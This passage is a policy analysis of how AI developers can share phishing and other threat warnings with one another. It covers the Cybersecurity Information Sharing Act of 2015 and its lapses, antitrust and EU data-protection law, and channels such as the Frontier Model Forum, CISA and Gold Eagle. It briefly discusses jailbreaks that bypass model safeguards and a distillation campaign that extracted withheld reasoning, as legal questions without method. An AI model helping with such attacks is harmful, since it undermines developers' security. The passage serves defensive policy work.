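Anthropic has had a new reason for caution since its shares were listed, which Constantin reports happened in November 2026. Research cited by Naghizadeh and Liu found that companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. A private warning about a failed phishing email is much less serious than a public announcement of a breach, but investors might not see the difference if the warning leaked. A company preparing to sell shares has similar reasons to delay such warnings until after the sale.

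A warning can also reveal what a company is building, as a full account of the Heron email would. Information about abuse of a developer's models is even riskier to share, because a leak would show attackers how the developer detects them.

Information has leaked through sharing channels. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems. NGSS, a security company, cut ties with CERT after claiming that CERT had passed information about software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. Separately, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

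The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a warning, the overall chance is about 5% with five recipients and 95% with 300. The Forum's confidentiality arrangements may lower the risk per recipient, and the sender can also remove details from the warning. *Sharing Is Caring*, a review of about a million records from a popular sharing platform, argues that this simple step makes the confidentiality objection weaker than many people suppose.

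Security companies arguably give up more by sharing than AI developers would, because threat intelligence is part of what they sell. Daniel says that sharing has "just moved competition further up the value chain", to what each company can do with the data. AI developers compete mainly on their models, so a rival that receives a phishing domain gains little commercially. But an AI developer has to describe attacks on itself, while security companies mostly share information about attacks on their customers.

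Companies can also gain from being seen to cooperate. Daniel wants corporate security chiefs to consider how well suppliers share threat intelligence when choosing between them. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists a better public image among the incentives, along with receiving reliable and relevant information in return. A government could also reward the developers that contribute most by giving them its own intelligence first. But customers and governments can reward useful warnings directly only if somebody publishes evidence of who sent them.

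### What companies report about their own sharing

Surveys of other industries show that more people value shared intelligence than provide it. SecurityWeek describes a survey of more than 300 IT professionals in which 94% considered sharing between US agencies and companies valuable, but only 37% shared their own findings with other companies or ISACs. SC Media (2015) reported another in which 43% of security professionals told only people inside their own company about the threats they found, while 81% wanted the government to share more with the private sector.

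FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* covers a 2016 survey by the security company McAfee of 500 security professionals, 42% of whom took part in sharing. According to The Paypers, 63% might contribute their own data if they could do it securely and privately, but only 24% were "very likely" to.

The free-rider game predicts that firms will want to receive more than they give, but the reasons people gave in the McAfee survey partly suggest other causes. Among those whose companies did not share, 54% blamed company policy, 24% industry regulation and 24% a lack of information. Only 21% mentioned concern that others could link the data to them or their employer. A policy against sharing may reflect a deliberate choice to protect the company's reputation, or it may be a general ban on sending internal information to outsiders, written without phishing domains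 in mind.

None of these surveys covered AI developers, and most are about ten years old. Several were run by security vendors, which have a commercial interest in the subject. Respondents also may not know their employers' practices. In a more recent survey by the security company Cyware, reported in BetaNews' *Threat intelligence is crucial but organizations struggle to use it*, 18% of respondents said their organisation belonged to an ISAC or similar body and 45% did not know whether it did.

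If company policy is a common obstacle, an AI developer could remove much of it with little effort. Its executives and lawyers could agree in advance on a short list of what the security team may send to rivals without further approval, such as phishing domains, sender addresses and descriptions of a lure with the project names removed. The analyst who receives Priya's report would then need only a few minutes to warn the other developers.

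## What competition and information-sharing law allows

A lawyer who approves that short list will check it against competition law, because the recipients are rivals, and against privacy and employment law, because some of the information concerns people. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 settles most of these questions for a phishing domain but far fewer for a list of suspicious customers. The Act has lapsed twice since September 2025.

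### Why rivals have to be careful what they tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can have an effect similar to agreeing on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, what they had last charged a particular customer. The Supreme Court found that these exchanges had kept prices steady in a market with few sellers, and held them unlawful. AI developers also sell in a market with few sellers.

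Courts judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn price-fixing outright. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage it caused, so company lawyers will be cautious even when they expect to win.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between companies and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), mobile phone operators had discussed their dealers' commissions at one meeting, and the EU's highest court held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. A company that only listens may also be liable, since it can hardly ignore what it has heard when it next sets its terms.

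The legal risk therefore depends mostly on what the companies discuss. The domain in the Heron email would not help a rival set its prices. The risk would be greater if the analyst who shared the domain added that the attack had delayed Heron's release to March, or named the bank that had complained. Those details would reveal a business plan and a customer, and a rival could use both.

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in their April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that they did not regard antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. They reasoned that this information is usually very technical, that sharing it can make networks safer, and that it differs from information about current or future prices, output and business plans. They would still apply the rule of reason to each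 case.

The statement appears to be still in effect. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that it refers to, but not the statement itself, and they do not seem to have withdrawn it since. However, it only describes how the agencies expect to use their discretion, and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The electric power industry's research institute obtained one in 2000 for a security-sharing programme.

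### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress went further than the agencies. Under the 2015 Act, a company may share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with any other company or with the government, whatever other laws provide, as long as it does so for a cybersecurity purpose. (Many lawyers and journalists call the statute "CISA 2015", although the agency CISA is a separate thing. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), even the senator who is blocking its renewal stands accused of confusing the two.)

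The definition of an indicator is broad. It covers information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself
- a method of getting a legitimate user to enable an attack unwittingly
- malicious command and control, meaning the attacker's remote direction of a compromised system
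- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

Phishing more or less means tricking a legitimate user, so most of what Priya's security team would want to share about the Heron email easily qualifies. The word "necessary" does limit what they can share, though. Rivals need to know that the attacker posed as someone with comments on a talk, but not what the talk was about.

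A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. Congress excluded actions that only break a consumer's terms of service or licence. Without that exclusion, a company could have treated a customer's sharing of a password with his brother as a cybersecurity threat.

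The Act's antitrust exemption applies when two or more private companies exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. A separate provision keeps certain conduct illegal, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. It also denies protection to exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists and information about future competitive planning. Heron's release date would be unprotected even if it appeared in a genuine warning.

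The protection from liability is wider than the antitrust exemption. A court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company over an indicator that it shared or received in accordance with the Act. The Act also does not require developers to share indicators or to act on warnings, including those from rivals.

In return, before sharing an indicator, the sender must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does this. In 2016 the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice published guidance that uses a spear-phishing email as an example. The sender's address, the malicious link, the attachment and the subject line can all be directly related to the threat, but the recipients' names and addresses normally are not.

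The duty covers only what the company knows at the time, so a company may lawfully share the address of a hijacked mailbox if it doesn't know the owner is innocent.

### Four things a developer might want to share

The Act clearly covers sharing a phishing domain. A fake login page is a means of getting a user to defeat a security control, the domain identifies that page, and blocking the domain serves a cybersecurity purpose. Even without the Act, it is hard to imagine an antitrust case over sharing a domain name. The same applies to the workshop trick and to the name of a person the attacker impersonates, since the false name is part of the method.

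It is doubtful whether information-sharing law covers **the identity of a suspected false job applicant**. Someone who applies under a false name to steal data is planning an unauthorised effort against the company's systems, and applies through a website and a video call. But at that stage the applicant may have done nothing to any system beyond submitting a form. If the company hires them, it grants the access itself, and lawyers could disagree about whether later misuse makes the application part of a "cybersecurity threat".

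Sharing an applicant's personal details raises more problems. If the suspicion is right, the applicant's identity is directly related to the threat, and the company need not remove it. But the suspicion may be wrong, or the name on the CV may belong to a real person whose identity the applicant stole. If several developers reject an honest applicant because of one analyst's hunch, the applicant might sue for defamation, or for discrimination if the hunch was based on an accent or a surname. A central body that kept a file of suspect applicants for employers to consult might also fall under US law on background checks. If the developers agreed not to hire anyone in the file, that would be a boycott, which the Act does not protect.

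It is safer to share traces, such as a reused delivery address or the network address behind a video interview, without the applicant's name. The rival can then recheck its own applicants and decide on each one independently.

The Act probably covers some jailbreaks, which are methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Whether it covers the rest is unclear because it defines a security control as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. A jailbreak that made a model reveal another customer's files would defeat such a control. One that made it explain how to build a weapon might not, because the harm falls on people outside the system, while the system keeps running and nobody steals data from it. A developer could reasonably argue that a model acting against its design has lost its integrity, but Congress was writing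 in 2015 about networks and databases.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He runs a sharing organisation, and his reading is optimistic. The uncertainty may not matter much in practice for jailbreaks, because information that falls outside the Act can still be shared, subject to ordinary law. A technical description of a flaw contains no prices or plans, so it should do well under the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. But the developer would have to make its case and could not count on an early dismissal.

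**A list of accounts suspected of adversarial distillation.** This is the most doubtful of the four. Distillation breaks the developer's terms of service, but the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes a mere breach of consumer terms. The developer can answer that many of these accounts are held under commercial terms, which the exclusion doesn't mention, or that their owners opened them by fraud. It would have a stronger case for the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI, in which users got around encryption to obtain reasoning that the company withholds, because that is recognisably a method of defeating a security control. The Act would more readily protect a description of the method than a list of the people who used it.

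A list of accounts is also, on its face, a list of customers. The developers would argue that Congress meant to stop rivals from dividing up customers, and that nobody competes for fraudulent accounts. A court might well agree, but some of the accounts might also serve resellers' genuine customers.

The antitrust risk also depends on what the recipients do with the evidence. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax compete with the companies that accuse them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each examine the evidence and close the accounts that break their own rules, each is acting independently. But if they agree that anyone on the list loses access to all three, a lawyer for the excluded company would call it a boycott of a competitor. This may be what Bloomberg's sources had in mind in April when they said that uncertainty about antitrust was limiting the exchange of information on distillation.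 Daniel thinks the Act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions that deal with distillation.

### Whether the Act is in force

Congress gave the Act a term of almost ten years, ending on 30 September 2025 (Justia, *6 U.S.C. § 1510*, 2019). Since then it has depended on short extensions attached to spending laws.

| Period | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original term |
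| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed | Congress did not renew it |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Law that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed | Congress did not renew it in time |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Spending law signed on 3 February |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Stopgap law signed on 2 September |

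Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) give the dates of the earlier extensions. For the latest extension, section 2011 of the stopgap bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the president signed the bill.

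The Act was still in force at the start of December 2026 but was due to expire within days. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the annual defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that he hoped to release a text that weekend. Either part of the package could extend the Act. The House's version of the defence bill would renew it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep that provision. The alternative is another short extension in the spending part. The White House has suggested a stopgap that could run through 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress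 returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

Few people in Congress object to the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to attach an amendment that would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment". Peters is retiring, and the committee may have a different chair in the new Congress.

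### What changes in a lapse

If the Act expires, companies can still legally share a phishing domain, but they lose the Act's protections. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists these as protections against liability, antitrust claims, disclosure under freedom-of-information law and regulators' use of shared information. Companies also lose the Act's permission to share information despite other laws, so a developer would have to check whether those laws, such as federal rules on stored communications, restrict what it may disclose from a customer's conversations.

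The Forum's agreement is a contract and would presumably continue. Its members would have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, which should be enough for sharing the Heron domain. They give less assurance about sharing a list of accounts, which was doubtful even under the Act.

Information that a company shared before the Act's expiry date stays protected, because the clause on the Act's duration keeps its provisions in force for earlier actions. A warning sent on 10 December would be covered even if somebody sued over it the following spring.

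It is less clear whether the liability protection covers a warning sent during a lapse in the act. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. The wording gives this reading some support, because Congress changed only the end date and the clause now describes one unbroken period from December 2015. But one of Peters's bills would expressly make the protection retroactive, which suggests that its drafters did not want to leave the point to interpretation. In any case, an analyst who finds a new phishing domain during a lapse can't know whether Congress will later protect her for sharing it.

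There is little evidence about the effect of the 2025 lapse. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs says that some organisations, which he does not name, stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Daniel, who can see what his members send, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but his members already had contracts and habits, and their lawyers had approved the arrangement years earlier. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. AI developers are more like those new organisations, because their own agreement was only six months old when the Act first lapsed.

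### The Forum's request for guidance

In June 2026, while the Act was in force, Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told a House subcommittee that the law was still unclear. He said effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about which security-related information companies can share under existing antitrust and export-control law. In a footnote, he added that guidance on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable".

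Meserole's request is modest, since he asked for an interpretation of existing law, not a new exemption, and said that he was not lobbying for specific measures. It also fits the analysis above, because the Act's definitions work least well for distillation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could respond without Congress by updating their 2014 statement with examples from AI. Alternatively, the Forum could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan, but it would have to describe the plan in some detail, and the department normally publishes such letters.

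Meserole did not explain the concern about export controls, but it could arise from US rules that restrict the transfer of certain technology abroad. Under these rules, showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and AI developers employ researchers from many countries. A domain name is not controlled technology, but a detailed account of how attackers extracted a model's hidden reasoning might include some, depending on how much it revealed about the model. The rules already make allowances for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, but regulators wrote those allowances with hacking tools in mind, and companies may want to know how far they extend to attacks on AI models.

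### Why an agreement to slow down is harder

In September and October 2026, antitrust law became part of a much larger argument over whether developers may agree to slow the development of their most powerful models. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Lehane disagreed about whether such an agreement would need an exemption. The US Justice Department was reportedly examining the sector at the time. This dispute is not evidence about whether developers may share phishing warnings.

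A rival can ignore the Heron domain, but under an agreement on pace, each company would give up some of its freedom in exchange for the others doing the same. It would release models later or train smaller ones than it would if it were competing. Customers would wait longer for better products, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

The developers would reply that the delay protects the public, but American courts have been unsympathetic to this kind of defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it held that this question was for Congress to decide.

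Two cases about cars are closer still. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean their diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Both cases show that an agreement about the pace of technical progress can break competition law even when nobody discusses prices. But the carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas the AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. That difference might persuade a regulator to leave them alone, but it is less likely to persuade an American court after the engineers' case.

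Amodei and Lehane may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies usually need no exemption to jointly ask for legislation, publish safety standards that each is free to adopt, or pause on their own initiative. A binding promise to pause only if the others do is more likely to need one, and the 2015 Act would not provide it, because such a promise contains no threat indicator and reveals a good deal about future competitive planning.

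If the same people discuss both phishing and the pace of AI development with other developers, an antitrust investigation could disrupt the sharing of phishing warnings. An investigator who suspected an unlawful agreement on pace would want the records of every meeting between the companies, including those about phishing. Developers could lower that risk by leaving the warnings to security staff who have no say over release dates, with a written agenda and a channel used only for warnings.

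### The European Union

The 2015 Act does not bind European regulators, and the EU has no equivalent exemption from Article 101. Its main law on sharing cybersecurity information is the NIS2 Directive of 2022. Article 29 requires member states to allow organisations within the directive's scope, and others where relevant, to exchange such information voluntarily. This includes indicators, attackers' techniques, vulnerabilities and near misses, so the article covers a phishing domain and the workshop trick.

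NIS2 applies to listed sectors, including cloud providers and data centres. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are therefore in scope for those businesses, but developing AI models is not a listed activity. A company that only develops models may have to join a sharing arrangement as an entity outside the directive's scope. Organisations in scope must tell the authorities when they join or leave an arrangement. The directive's preamble states that these arrangements have to respect competition and data-protection law, so Article 29 encourages sharing but does not protect anyone whose sharing breaks those laws.

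Data protection law often restricts the sharing of threat intelligence more than competition law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an email address is usually personal data and an IP address often is. A company needs a legal basis to share them, most likely its own or the recipient's legitimate interest in security. The regulation's preamble recognises network security as such an interest, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company must also weigh that interest against the rights of the person concerned, and it needs a further legal basis to send the data to the United States.

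Warnings about the Heron email would probably pass this test, because the attacker's address is needed to block the attack and reveals little about anyone else. A list of suspected distillers or false applicants would be much less likely to pass. The people on it generally have a right to learn who holds their data and to object. Allegations of fraud may also count as data about criminal offences, which private companies can process only where the law specifically allows it. A developer that operates on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore find it simplest to share the domain and the method everywhere and withhold the names.

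## Who should run the channel: developers, existing sharing centres or government

Once the lawyers agree that Priya's company may share the phishing domain and the workshop trick, the company has to decide where to send them. In early December 2026 it could use the Frontier Model Forum, an established centre such as the IT-ISAC, or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The government has also planned a sharing centre for AI, created advisory councils and opened a clearinghouse for software flaws, but none of these is known to carry phishing warnings between AI developers.

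The choice of who should run the channel depends on which companies can join, how fast a warning gets through, who else sees it, what legal protection the sender has, and whether the channel is working today.

### The Forum and the IT-ISAC

The Forum connects six companies that could well receive the next Heron email. Their technical teams deal with one another directly under a signed agreement, so they can share warnings without waiting for an intermediary. But the Forum doesn't publish how long warnings take to arrive, limits the agreement to threats "unique to frontier AI", and doesn't include developers such as xAI and Cohere.

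The IT-ISAC has no such limit on subject matter. In its 2025 article, it wrote that its members regularly discuss AI-related threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. It also exchanges intelligence with other industries' centres through their National Council, and has established ways of sharing sensitive information with the government. It argued that the government would do better to use these arrangements than to pay for a new organisation "to do what is already being done".

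This is persuasive for the Heron domain, since any technology company can block a domain. It is less persuasive for a full account of an attempt to steal model weights, because Priya's company would say less to a large audience. As a compromise modelled on the special interest groups, the IT-ISAC could host a small closed group for AI developers, with published conditions for joining and a neutral operator. Phishing would clearly be within its scope. It is unclear how many leading developers belong to the IT-ISAC, or whether they would send their most sensitive warnings to a group they don't control.

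### The AI-ISAC that has not opened

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. (A separate private organisation in Florida uses the same name.) According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the office of the White House's national cyber director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology, as the existing ones each serve a sector, such as water or finance.

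On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity work, said a draft memo was still circulating among agencies, with several options open and no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were trying to avoid duplicating what private companies already had, and to balance government and industry leadership. Andersen also wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". The leading developers had already signed the Forum's agreement more than ten months before he spoke.

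Nothing published since then shows that the AI-ISAC has opened. The plan's stated purpose is to spread information about AI threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive expects AI companies to exchange information there and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about threats such as sophisticated phishing. If the centre does open, it might therefore help a hospital more than the AI engineers whom attackers target next.

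### What CISA does with a report

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It explains how to report through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans defences with companies. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook after practising on simulated attacks in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI.

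Reporting is voluntary. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should send, including a description of the incident, how and when the company noticed it, which AI systems it affected, technical traces such as IP addresses, and a label showing how widely the information may be shared. CISA then checks the report, compares it with information from other sources and decides whom to tell. It may alert other companies, plan a response with its partners or publish general advice.

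CISA wrote the playbook for incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems", and it is debatable whether a fake login page qualifies. Priya's company wouldn't need to settle this, because CISA also takes ordinary incident reports through its website. CISA says in its FAQ that the JCDC also works with companies that are not members, so this channel, unlike the Forum, is open to a small developer. Under the 2015 Act, indicators that a company sends to CISA normally go on to several other departments, including Justice and Defense.

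### ANCHOR-CI and the missing legal protection

From 2006, companies and agencies discussed threats to critical infrastructure through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS ended it in March 2025 and in July 2026 replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Smart Cities Dive describes four types of council: for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. CISA approves the members. AI developers might fit into an industry council, but there is no public sign that one has been set up for them.

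These councils exist mainly to advise. The notice that created them, as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, refers to "reviewing the current threat environment" and forming recommendations. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) summarises their output as group advice to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A council could tell the secretary that AI developers keep receiving emails from fake conference contacts, but it couldn't get a phishing domain into a rival developer's mail filter within hours.

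The main complaint about ANCHOR-CI is that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says companies valued these protections most because they let executives discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the "legal exposures" that discourage companies from sharing. Jennifer Lyn Walker of the WaterISAC called ANCHOR-CI "concerning" because it lacks the protections and because DHS established it for only two years, though the department can renew it. The software trade group BSA was more positive and expects faster sharing and better-coordinated responses.

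DHS exempted the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise require open meetings. CyberScoop presents this as a difference from CIPAC, but Smart Cities Dive reports that CIPAC's meetings had the same exemption. The exemption does not protect participants from lawsuits.

The gap hardly matters for the Heron domain while the 2015 Act is in force. It would matter if an intruder had taken over Priya's account and her company wanted to tell other companies what the intruder had read and which controls had failed. Much of that description would not count as an indicator, though other companies would learn more from it than from the domain.

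### The July 2026 coordination group

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, would share software flaws found by AI models. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, but that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would not name them. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group is called Gold Eagle. A White House official told reporters that it would stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that engineers from government and industry would decide which to fix first.

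Gold Eagle does not cover phishing of developers' staff. The Heron email deceives a person and exploits no software flaw, so a vendor has nothing to fix. If an attacker combined such an email with an unknown flaw in Priya's browser, the flaw would belong in Gold Eagle, but the email would still need another channel.

Some evidence suggests that the group is working. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says that in August CISA and the Treasury launched software that takes in reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify open a case in VINCE, which CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. No public count shows how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies thinking of taking part to consider how Gold Eagle will handle liability and confidentiality.

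The government made the announcement six weeks after the president's order of 2 June, while the AI-ISAC had no launch date more than six months after the Action Plan. A fixed task and an existing system to build on probably explain the difference in speed. The AI-ISAC's planners still had to decide who would lead it.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who can join | Speed | Who else sees a warning | Legal protection | Working in early December 2026? |
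|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Direct contact; no published times | Other members | Members' agreement; the 2015 Act for indicators | Yes |
| IT-ISAC | Technology companies that become members | No published times | Members, and other centres or government if the sender allows it | The 2015 Act for indicators | Yes |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Unknown | Probably government and infrastructure companies | Undecided | No sign that it has opened |
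| CISA | Anyone can report | Depends on CISA's checks | Other federal agencies, and companies CISA decides to warn | The 2015 Act, including limits on public disclosure | Yes |
| ANCHOR-CI | Members approved by CISA | Works through meetings | Officials and companies on the council | Closed meetings; no liability protection of its own | Created in July; no known council for AI developers |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and infrastructure companies, mostly unnamed | Handles software flaws only | Agencies and the software's makers | Unsettled | Yes, but not for phishing |

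The entries for the 2015 Act hold only while it is in force.

### The Heron warning by two routes

Suppose Priya's company detects the email on day 1 and sends a warning to both the Forum and CISA that afternoon. The delays in this example are invented because neither organisation publishes its actual delays.

To share the warning through the Forum, the company first has to decide whether it qualifies. If a lawyer insists on knowing what the attacker wanted, the warning may go no further. If the company has agreed in advance that any tailored attack on its staff counts, an analyst can remove the names of Priya and her project and send the rest within an hour. The warning then has to reach whoever runs the mail filter at each of the other five companies. Suppose it does, and they start blocking the domain on day 2. Nobody has yet told xAI, Cohere or the workshop's organisers, who could have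 warned every speaker on the programme.

CISA will take the report whatever the attacker wanted. The analyst fills in a form, and the report waits alongside others from hospitals and water companies. CISA confirms that the page is malicious and asks an intelligence agency whether it recognises the server. The answer could be the most valuable information in the exchange, but getting it may also cause the longest delay. If the answer is classified, CISA can share it only with people who have security clearances, or must wait until somebody approves an unclassified version. Suppose CISA gets the domain to every developer, inside and outside the Forum, and they start blocking it on day 5.

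In the earlier example of five developers, the attacker wrote to a new one every two days. Suppose the attacker uses the same domain throughout, and the developers targeted on days 2 and 6 belong to the Forum while those targeted on days 4 and 8 do not. The Forum's warning stops the attempts on days 2 and 6, and CISA's stops those on days 6 and 8, so using both stops three. If the Forum's members did not start blocking the domain until day 7, its warning would stop neither attempt.

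Sending the same short warning through both routes takes an analyst a few extra minutes, so a company has little reason to choose only one. It could also send the phishing domain to the IT-ISAC and the fuller account only to the Forum. Recipients would get some duplicates, which software can remove.

### What government adds and what it may cost

A government can tell developers things they could not find out themselves, such as which foreign agency runs a server or whom it plans to target next. It can also reach think tanks, suppliers and small developers that belong to no industry body. Its prosecutors can charge the people behind a domain or ask a court to seize it, but companies can often get a phishing page removed without a court, as Cloudflare did in 2022.

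Political change has already damaged the government's channels. CyberScoop reports that the end of CIPAC surprised infrastructure companies and that many lost access to threat intelligence they relied on. Industry representatives said some sectors stopped discussing certain sensitive matters with the government. Replacing CIPAC took about 15 months. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, calls the loss of CIPAC and the lapse of the 2015 Act in the same year a "double whammy". CISA was not well prepared for the lapse. On 26 September 2025, four days before the Act was due to expire, the department's inspector general published *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a report on what would happen to the automated exchange of indicators after the Act expired.

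It has since become less clear which part of government a developer should call. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure companies and civil society. Geller (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026) noted that CISA had no visible role in it. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure companies.

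CISA's absence could also weaken developers' legal protection. When a company gives indicators to the federal government, the 2015 Act protects it from lawsuits only if it uses the process that DHS runs, with a few exceptions. A developer that emailed the Heron domain to the task force might therefore have less protection than one that sent it to CISA.

A developer may also hesitate to confide in a government that can delay its products. Gold reports that the White House had put an export-control ban on Anthropic, later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. Neither step is reported to have been related to phishing, but a company waiting to release a model has a reason not to volunteer that an intruder got into an engineer's account. The Act restricts what regulators can do with shared indicators, which gives a developer some reassurance about sharing a phishing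 domain but less about having a frank conversation.

These drawbacks apply mostly to what companies tell the government. A developer's security team can receive a warning from an agency without the developer admitting anything. The government could therefore help a good deal by sending more of what it knows to existing channels, even if developers never reported another failed phishing email to it.

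### Existing channels, public oversight and wider membership

Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that existing channels are faster than new institutions, and the events of the past two years support him. CIPAC took more than a year to replace and the AI-ISAC has not appeared, while Gold Eagle began work quickly with the help of a system that CISA already had. Meserole's existing channels also included the voluntary arrangements that many developers have with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he said complement the ISACs.

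But an existing channel is fast only for its members. xAI does not benefit from the Forum's head start until the Forum admits xAI or agrees to warn it. Cohere's Gomez, who wants the public and government to have more say, would object to leaving that decision to the current members.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US non-profit, proposes a larger role for government. It wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that 16 sectors now have, and to put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that CISA suits the role because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross sectors. Designation would give developers access to government services, often free, including incident response and threat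 intelligence prepared for them.

That could help a small developer that cannot afford a commercial intelligence subscription. It would not by itself get rivals to warn each other, since a company can receive government intelligence without telling its competitors anything. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, also expects agencies to fight over who leads. He thinks frontier models will eventually be covered, perhaps under an existing sector such as information technology. In that case the IT-ISAC would be the natural place for developers' warnings, much as it argued in 2025.

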